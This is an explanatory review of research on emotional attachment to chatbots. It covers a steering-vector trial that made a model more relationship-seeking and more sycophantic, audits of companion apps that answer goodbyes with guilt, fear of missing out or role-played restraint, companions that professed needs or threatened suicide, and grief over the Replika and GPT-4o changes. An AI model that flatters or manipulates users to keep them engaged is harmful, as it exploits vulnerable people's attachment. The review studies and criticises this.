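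The groups were not well matched at the start. In the personal group, 32% already chose AI, compared with 20% in the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. This may be because the groups lost different kinds of people, as only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for differences they had not measured.

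People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. One standard deviation more validation went with about twice the odds. This correlation may not be causal, because a person who is already warming to the chatbot will probably tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate.

The researchers acknowledge that a stated preference may not match behaviour, and nobody checked whether participants actually called their friends less. Preferring AI is also different from depending on it. In the same trial, people assigned personal topics moved furthest towards preferring AI, but Fang and colleagues found that, for a given amount of use, they ended with slightly lower emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics.

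### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to a chatbot that shows relationship-seeking behaviour. Such a chatbot acts like a friend by joking, professing feelings, claiming to have had life experiences or showing personal interest in the user.

The researchers needed a way to vary this behaviour by degrees. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and between layers it represents the text as lists of numbers. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify, and trained an extra list of numbers, called a steering vector, to add to the model's own. They used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one detached, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the detached reply more likely. They controlled the strength of the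 effect by multiplying the vector by a number before adding it. The trial used five multipliers: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

Instructing the model to be friendly would have been easier, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

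The method that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. Participants with a friendlier chatbot therefore probably also had a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate their effects.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the study. They talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. The researchers also gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

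In a second study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and came back about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within each one.

The table shows how much higher people scored, on average, with the two friendlier settings than with the two more detached ones. All scores run from 0 to 100.

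| Outcome over the month | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |

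People rated the friendlier chatbot 11 points more engaging than the detached one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. More than half of this narrowing came from people warming to the detached chatbot, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of the friendlier one fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much friendliness people want in the long run.

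Separation distress, by contrast, rose. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The average rating increased by about two points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with friendlier chatbots. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of that sadness may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed.

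In this trial, the feeling of being understood, which is meant to bring users back, declined by 1.7 points a week for everyone. It declined faster with the friendlier chatbots, although they still scored about ten points higher on average. The feeling may therefore help to start the habit, but here it did not grow with the habit.

The results by conversation topic fit the account by Shi and colleagues better. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Reliance meant wishing they could discuss problems with it between sessions and acting on its advice. Some gap is to be expected because a debate about tax policy produces little personal advice to act on, but that explains the gap's growth less easily. Over the same period, the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points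 to 9.

Whether a chatbot remembered its users made surprisingly little difference in the British trial. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots that remember users can increase attachment, and participants noticed whether theirs remembered them. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and they rated it only about three points closer to a friend when it had memory. The trial lasted a month, which may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

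Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of 0.5, and the friendliest setting put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical chatbot released in 2025 sat at about 0.28 and that chatbots had been getting friendlier since 2023. A company that adjusted its chatbot only for engagement would probably end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment.

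### Saying goodbye

At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money, which makes it a better sign of attachment than another questionnaire. The 44% who chose to say goodbye averaged 66 out of 100 on the separation distress scale, compared with 36 for those who didn't.

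Politeness probably explains many of these goodbyes. Kirk and colleagues report that the odds of people saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that implies roughly 28% did so after one conversation of a few minutes, when they had hardly had time to get attached. Friendlier chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than detached ones, partly because people said goodbye to the coldest version surprisingly often. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

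After a month of conversations, participants with friendlier chatbots were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. So were those who had discussed emotional topics, by 7.5 points. In the study with a single conversation, neither effect was detectable a month later. This is some of the better evidence that repetition matters, because the researchers randomly assigned both the chatbot and the topic, but it measures only what people intended to do.

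### No measurable gain in health

Making the chatbot friendlier did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health, which suggests that they did not become attached to it because it was doing them good. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined them into a score for emotional health and another for social health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.10. Both intervals rule out even what Cohen called a small effect on average, but not a large effect on a few people.

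Friendlier chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also tried to interpret the small gap in emotional health between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who talked about politics every day ended up somewhat better off, while those who talked about their feelings ended up about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from doing something more useful, without harming them directly. This comparison is tentative because it is made across the two studies.

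A month with a friendlier chatbot also made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues argue that something similar happened in their trial, since the friendlier chatbot became less appealing while separation distress rose.

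To see whether this happened within individuals, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant. "Liking" was the trend in how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and "wanting" was the trend in separation distress. They then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% (engagement) | 13.8% (satiation) |
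| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (dependency) | 18.1% (disengagement) |

The researchers say the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose showed signs of forming a dependency. They express the chatbot's effect on this group as a "number needed to harm", which is the number of people who must be exposed for one more to have the bad outcome. It equals 1 / (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ is the share of exposed people with the outcome and p₀ is the share in the comparison group.

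Among 1,000 people with a friendlier chatbot, about 43 more would show the dependency profile than among 1,000 people with a more detached one, or one extra case for every 23 people. The increase was the same for people who discussed emotional topics compared with those who discussed politics. People who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier chatbot would have about 91 more cases per 1,000 than people who discussed politics with a detached one, or one extra case for every 11 people. This last comparison is the closest to using a companion chatbot.

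These would be worrying numbers if the profile really meant dependency, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

The 23% covers everyone in the trial, including people who debated policy with a deliberately cold chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.70 for the combined comparison, which can be used to estimate the shares behind the number 11. About 27% of people who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier chatbot had the dependency profile, compared with about 18% of those who discussed politics with a detached one. Two thirds of the cases in the first group would probably have appeared anyway. It seems unlikely that nearly a fifth of people become dependent on a detached chatbot by discussing politics with it.

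The profile may largely reflect two barely related trends. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If these trends were completely unrelated, 28% of participants would show both (0.68 × 0.41), but only 23% did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the size of the dependency group is not in itself evidence that they became disconnected.

The individual trends may also be noisy. Each person's wanting trend rests on four weekly answers to a single question, and the main analysis counts only its direction, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. The statistical model pulls uncertain trends towards the average, as is usual with noisy data. Because the average rose, mostly in the last week, someone whose answers hardly changed would tend to count as wanting the chatbot more. Sadness that conversations are over is also only a rough measure of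 wanting, since people can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one.

Noise of this kind should affect all the groups about equally, so it can't easily explain why the profile was more common with friendlier chatbots. But that difference is uncertain. The team tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which corresponds to a 95% interval from about zero to 87 extra cases per 1,000. The combined result is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. It seems likely that a friendly chatbot and emotional conversation together push some people towards this pattern, even if "dependency" is too strong a word for it.

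The profile is not a diagnosis, and it does not show whether people needed the chatbot to manage their feelings or had difficulty limiting their use. The trial could not have tested the second, because it required everyone to talk to the chatbot every weekday. A better test would be to observe whether and how much people use the chatbot once they are no longer paid to.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that a few weeks of daily conversation will make most people dependent, although word games are a demanding comparison because many people play them every day by choice. With fewer than about a hundred people in each group, the trial could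 also easily have missed a small minority who became strongly attached.

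## Leaving a chatbot and losing one

Two parts of emotional dependence are difficulty limiting use, which people discover when they try to leave a chatbot, and distress at doing without it, which they discover when the chatbot changes or disappears. The two don't always go together, and some people are distressed after leaving but still able to stop. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who had played a prince guarded by a female knight in a chat app. He uninstalled the app when he realised that he was thinking about that world constantly, and afterwards he felt empty.

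### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot even though they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched past conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was about 12% for both Flourish, a well-being app, and a companion from an earlier experiment. It passed 50% in the longest conversations. A reply to a farewell that discourages people from leaving would therefore appear in a minority of conversations but reach many of the most engaged users.

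To find out how companion apps reply, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then announced that it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of manipulative replies)
- implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot, which plays on guilt (21%)
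- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user will miss, which plays on fear of missing out (16%)
- role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Across the five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4%. The researchers overstate this as "nearly half" in their closing discussion. Flourish produced no manipulative replies.

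These rates come from very short conversations with a simulated user, so they may not match what people see after months with the same companion. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way.

### Warm and manipulative goodbyes

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has to sleep because she has a job interview in the morning. "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow" is warm and accepts that she is going. "I'll be so lonely until you come back" implies that she should look after the chatbot. "Before you go, there's something you should know about interviews" withholds information to keep her there. If the chatbot had noticed that she had the wrong time, it could write, "Your interview is at nine, not ten." That might also delay her, but it would help her, and she could leave as soon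 as she had read it.

About a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative without any of the replies about leaving too soon, the most common tactic in the audit. A sceptic could argue that the researchers counted ordinary friendliness as manipulation in that category. It includes "You're leaving already?", which is harder to classify because friends say it to each other affectionately and nobody takes it as a serious attempt to stop them.

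In a study described below, one young adult's companion chatbot told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. The reply did not discourage him from leaving, but it set an expectation that he would return. Whether that is a problem probably depends on whether he would feel free to stay away that night.

### Why people stay after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The researchers then had them say goodbye and randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

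| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (comparison group) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

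The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. This sounds more dramatic than it is, because people in the comparison group sent hardly any messages and the difference in time was about 80 seconds. Anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" also had to reply, which would raise the message count almost automatically.

Curiosity kept participants talking after the hint, while the more forceful replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people replied politely, much as participants in the 1990s were polite to computers. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though Jessie had just role-played restraining them.

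In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. The hint evidently delays people even if they have no bond with the chatbot, so staying an extra minute is not a sign of dependence. The experiments can't show how the tactics affect people who are already attached. Guilt might have a much stronger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

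When 1,137 people read a goodbye and its reply, those who saw the chatbot beg or restrain the user were much more inclined to give up the app. Their average scores were 70 and 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint, which kept people longest, scored only 43, so a company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would probably miss it.

### Companions that profess needs

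In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had entered a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, while others used ChatGPT, Claude or another general-purpose chatbot.

Several companions expressed needs of their own. One woman would say good morning and tell her companion she loved it, and it would ask over and over whether she meant it. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. She did end the relationship, but the threat left her afraid to try another.

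Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. Software had such patterns before generative AI, for example in pop-ups that imply the user is letting someone down by declining an offer. These patterns can bring in money for the company. In one interview, a woman whose companion had quarrelled with her and blocked her used up her free messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more.

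This study can't show how common such behaviour is, because some of the 16 participants had posted publicly about their relationships and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The difficulty of leaving varied a lot among the participants. Six of the 16 relationships had ended. One man decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because its characters moved and gestured so convincingly. His trouble keeping to his decision is closer to dependence than anything in the experiments with Jessie.

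### Designed, learned or copied

Clinging replies could have three origins. A company might instruct its chatbot to discourage people from leaving. It might instead train the chatbot to prolong conversations, and guilt-inducing replies would then be rewarded even if no employee had thought of them. Or the chatbot might have learned them from human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes and possessive lovers. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle the question.

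Flourish's results show that a company can avoid these replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its results fit the idea that commercial incentives matter, but they don't prove that the other companies wrote the tactics deliberately. The suicide threat seems likely to have come from human writing, because another user had based that character on a mentally ill character in a book. Other features must be at least partly deliberate. One woman's companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. The model may have produced the wording, but someone had to build a system that let it message her first.

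Chen and Hiniker's definition suggests that the patterns have a purpose, and they describe companions as "designed to hold onto their users", but interviews with users can establish only the effect. To tell the three origins apart, researchers would need the companies' instructions and training records, or would at least need to test the same model with and without the instructions. The distinction matters for rules against manipulative design because a ban on deliberate tricks would not cover behavior that a chatbot acquired in training.

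### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt with paying subscribers now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or whether it would last, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

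*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold but remained small, going from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so many users were also angry about losing something they had paid for.

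The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether, though the app still worked. These users no longer saw their companion as the same one once it turned them down, even though it looked the same.

In a separate survey, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and to rate how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more, which suggests that their mourning ratings reflected more than disappointment. However, the team recruited participants through Replika's official online communities, which probably attract its keenest users, and people are not always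 good at predicting how a loss will affect them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, although OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to it that April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored the model as an option within days. It announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

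People protested the removal of GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, with some posts expressing both. One user who treated the model as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another objected to the loss of choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A third had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

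Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a clear reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
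| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but fewer than half of these posts gave it. The figures describe posts rather than people, so the most active campaigners count for more. The 6,270 accounts in the sample averaged about ten posts each. Wu also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

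A less sympathetic reading is that people became attached to GPT-4o because it was so responsive to their emotions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that such a model can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. The paper also suggests that attachment research supports reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. But a person can grieve for a model and still be right that its replacement writes worse dialogue for their novel. Users' complaints about fairness also don't depend on whether the model was good for them.

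Some of the changes users notice may not come from a new model. In the Reddit community for people with AI partners, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that in 22% of discussions about models, users reported a drifting personality even when the version had stayed the same. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who try to keep a companion stable by writing instructions for how it should behave or by moving it to another service.

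### Measuring grief after updates

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), written for Harvard, describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compares the two events. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that people who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for its former state.

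The difference between the two forums fits the idea that attachment drives grief, since Replika is sold for close relationships and ChatGPT is not. But the events also differed in other ways. Replika's companions began, without warning, to reject sexual advances they had previously welcomed, while OpenAI had advertised the launch of GPT-5.

Posts also show what a forum is like rather than how each member is doing. In the earlier Replika study, the number of posts per day quadrupled after the change. Some of the rise in negative posts must reflect people who came because they were upset, while contented users had no reason to post more. A mention of depression in a post also doesn't establish that the writer has it.

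In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship, and had suitable Reddit data for 19. For each of those 19, they compared the two weeks after the change with the previous 90 days, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The increases were generally larger when the change removed or restricted something that had sustained the relationship.

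The method is biased towards finding distress, though. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had lost access completely or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the many updates that nobody minded.

### Whether grief is a sign of dependence

Grief shows that someone valued what they lost. People grieve for friends and pets, and we don't usually conclude that they were dependent on them. Some participants in the British trial were sad to part with the chatbot after only a month of conversations, so it isn't surprising that people who had talked to GPT-4o for over a year were upset when it was removed.

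Distress at a short interruption is better evidence of dependence than distress at a permanent loss. It is normal to mourn a friend who has died, but being unable to cope while a friend is away for the weekend suggests a problem. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o concern losses that users believed were permanent or might be, so they can't distinguish dependence from normal grief. Researchers would have to follow the same people through a brief outage, see how they managed their feelings without the chatbot, and check again some months later.

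Some users do describe the kind of need that dependence involves. In one post that Lai quotes, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression and ends, "He's my everything." Removing the model overnight could seriously harm someone in that position. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does. Both points seem right. A user's grief may be ordinary even if it is unwise to rely so heavily on a product that its maker can change at any time.

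The way a chatbot changes also affects how much people mourn. In one experiment in the 2024 Replika paper, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for an update that changed nothing. The rating was 39 if they could also go back to the old version. In another experiment, even an improvement caused some mourning if it let the companion love hundreds of other users at once. Advance notice may also reduce the sense of loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before a conversation with an AI ended for good, especially if they were strongly attached.

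The hope of getting a companion back can also keep people stuck. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who closely read about 800 Reddit posts, found that people who thought a loss was final tended to reflect on it and move on, while those who thought they could reverse it kept trying. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. One user kept feeding old conversations and letters into a chatbot to revive a lost companion, knowing that she would "glitch, and die again". The user felt addicted and could not stop, which goes beyond grief because ordinary mourning doesn't involve difficulty limiting use.

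## Approval through likes and recommendation feeds

People got approval through social media years before they could get it from a chatbot, so researchers have had longer to study the effects. People speak of approval from an algorithm in three situations, and in all of them less of the approval comes from the software than it may seem.

When someone taps the heart on a holiday photo, the platform adds one to the count. The company decides who can see the total, but any approval comes from the person who tapped, and they may have done it only to be polite.

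A post's reach is the number of people a platform's recommender system shows it to. Reach reflects a forecast of how viewers will behave, and the forecast may be wrong. Even so, someone who spends a week making a video that reaches only 200 people may feel that "the algorithm" has rejected them.

A feed can also make people feel understood. Suppose a woman wants to leave her job but has told nobody, and TikTok shows her one video after another about people who quit. She may feel that the app has recognized what she wants, or even given her permission to do it. The people in the videos may approve of quitting, but they don't know her, and the system chose the videos because they held the attention of people with similar viewing histories. It would have shown her videos about staying in a job if those had held these people's attention for longer.

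Likes and reach are easy to confuse because each affects the other. Likes help determine which posts a platform shows people (Fortune, 2019). *Paper Skygest*, a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that users liked and reposted items near the top at much higher rates. This was presumably partly because the ranking put more interesting papers first, but people also can't like what they never see. If one viewer in ten likes a photographer's pictures, a picture that reaches 1,000 people gets 100 likes and one that reaches 200 gets 20. To the photographer, approval seems to have fallen by 80%, although the same share of viewers liked each picture.

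### How likes can change expectations

Reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and programs learn from rewards, offers a simple account of how someone comes to expect approval. After each reward, the person's expectation moves by a fraction of the gap between what came and what they expected:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

The gap is called the prediction error, and the fraction α the learning rate. In a hypothetical example, a new user with a learning rate of 0.2 starts out expecting no likes, gets ten on each of the first twenty posts, and then gets five on each of the next two.

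| Post | Likes expected | Likes received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10 | +6.4 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 10 | +1.3 |
| 21 | 9.9 | 5 | −4.9 |
| 22 | 8.9 | 5 | −3.9 |

Someone who gets ten likes on every post is delighted at first but hardly surprised by the twentieth. Five likes would have pleasantly surprised them on the second post but disappoint them on the twenty-first. If expectations adjust this way, a chatbot that praised everything equally would soon stop surprising its users, though they might still notice if the praise stopped. People could also get used to less approval, since each further post with five likes would disappoint them a little less than the last.

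The number of likes people want varies widely. Wallace and Buil (2021, *Hiding Instagram Likes*) asked American Instagram users how many likes they would need to be satisfied with a post. Half said 25 or fewer, while a quarter said about 100 or more.

### Likes and the timing of posts

The rule describes only what people expect. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes also affect what people do, specifically how soon they post again. They adapted a theory of how laboratory rats decide how fast to press a lever for food. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would bring. The more likes people have been getting, the more they lose by waiting, so the theory predicts that they will post sooner.

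The researchers fitted this model to just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their recent rate of likes was high for them. On the forums, the wait was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which people post at their own steady pace and ignore likes, so almost a third of them may not have been responding to likes in this way.

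Records of past posts can't fully establish that likes caused the difference. Someone on holiday may post more often and also get more likes because their photos are better. The researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Posts received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, with the order varied between participants. People took about 11% longer to post when they received fewer likes.

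So likes train behaviour, but the effect is modest. With an 18% change, someone who posted every 44 hours would post every 36 hours, which is far from compulsive. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive.

Habit may matter more than likes for the people who post most. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* analysed 2,696 Twitter users and found that a mixture of reward learning and habit explained their posting. Frequent posters were more habitual, while younger people and women adjusted their posting more to the response they got. Anderson and Wood (2021) argue that habits can keep people using social media even when they want to cut down. If so, someone who can't stop posting may no longer be seeking approval, and removing likes might do little to help.

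### Adolescents' sensitivity to likes

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) used a similar model to compare 7,718 Instagram users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, meaning they changed their posting more in response to likes.

This difference was small compared with the variation among individuals (Cohen's d = 0.08). A randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. The true gap could be wider, because the method estimates individual learning rates poorly. In tests on simulated users, the estimates had a correlation of just 0.18 with the true values, and such noise tends to make group differences look smaller. The posts date from 2014 and 2015, when Instagram still showed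 posts in chronological order.

To study mood, the team had 92 adolescents aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults aged 30 to 40 choose ready-made memes to post. For seven minutes their posts got 28 to 34 likes, and for the next seven they got 6 to 18. Mood then fell by 6.0 points out of 100 among the adolescents and 2.7 among the adults. This is decent evidence that adolescents mind a sudden drop in likes more than adults do, but the half with more likes always came first, so the adolescents may have tired of the memes sooner. The researchers also expected adolescents to cut back on posting more than adults did, but found no sign of this.

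The likes in this experiment were ratings that 40 strangers had given each meme beforehand. Silence from friends about a selfie might hurt much more. Cipolletta, Malighetti and colleagues (2020), in *How Can Adolescents Benefit from the Use of Social Networks?*, interviewed 40 Italians aged 11 to 16 about how they saw themselves and others. Participants accepted themselves more after receiving a like and felt more socially isolated after receiving none. Whether they had received positive feedback mattered more than whether they used Instagram.

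da Silva Pinho and colleagues also scanned the brains of 96 people aged 18 to 24 and linked sensitivity to likes with the volume of several regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. That analysis was exploratory, and a single scan can't show whether years of likes affected the brain or whether people with certain brains respond more to likes.

### What happened when platforms hid the count

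In an experiment called Project Daisy, Meta tested whether hiding like counts on Instagram and Facebook would relieve pressure on users. Users could see how many likes their own posts got, but not how many other people's posts got. Harvard's Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI) pieced together the results from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

When Instagram tested hiding like counts, likes became less important to users, and people who tried the change reported that it was good for them and for others. One was pleased that nobody else would notice if a post flopped. But users found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and revenue fell by about 1%. On Facebook, teenagers also reported benefits, while older users had hardly worried about likes before the change. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called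 it "a judgment call". In May 2021 the company released the feature as a setting that users had to turn on.

Other accounts of the test are less favourable. Screenagers quotes a Wall Street Journal article that said the change didn't improve life for teenagers. In Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says the change affected how people felt much less than the company had expected. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the Harvard one. Teenagers could worry less about likes, and say so when asked, without becoming noticeably happier overall.

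The artist Ben Grosser, who makes browser extensions that remove numbers such as like counts, thinks the way Instagram designed its hiding of likes guaranteed a weak result. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he objects that people could not truly hide their own like counts and that every other number, such as the comment count, stayed on the screen.

An independent trial also found little change. For *The Uneven Benefits of Hiding Social Cues*, researchers built their own version of an Instagram app and randomly assigned 140 young adults to use it for 21 days with or without visible metrics. Among the 123 people in the final analysis, hiding metrics had no significant average effect on positive emotion, the balance of good and bad feelings, or flourishing. Perceived social support was slightly higher with hidden metrics, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.046)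 and weakened when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The researchers tested six outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

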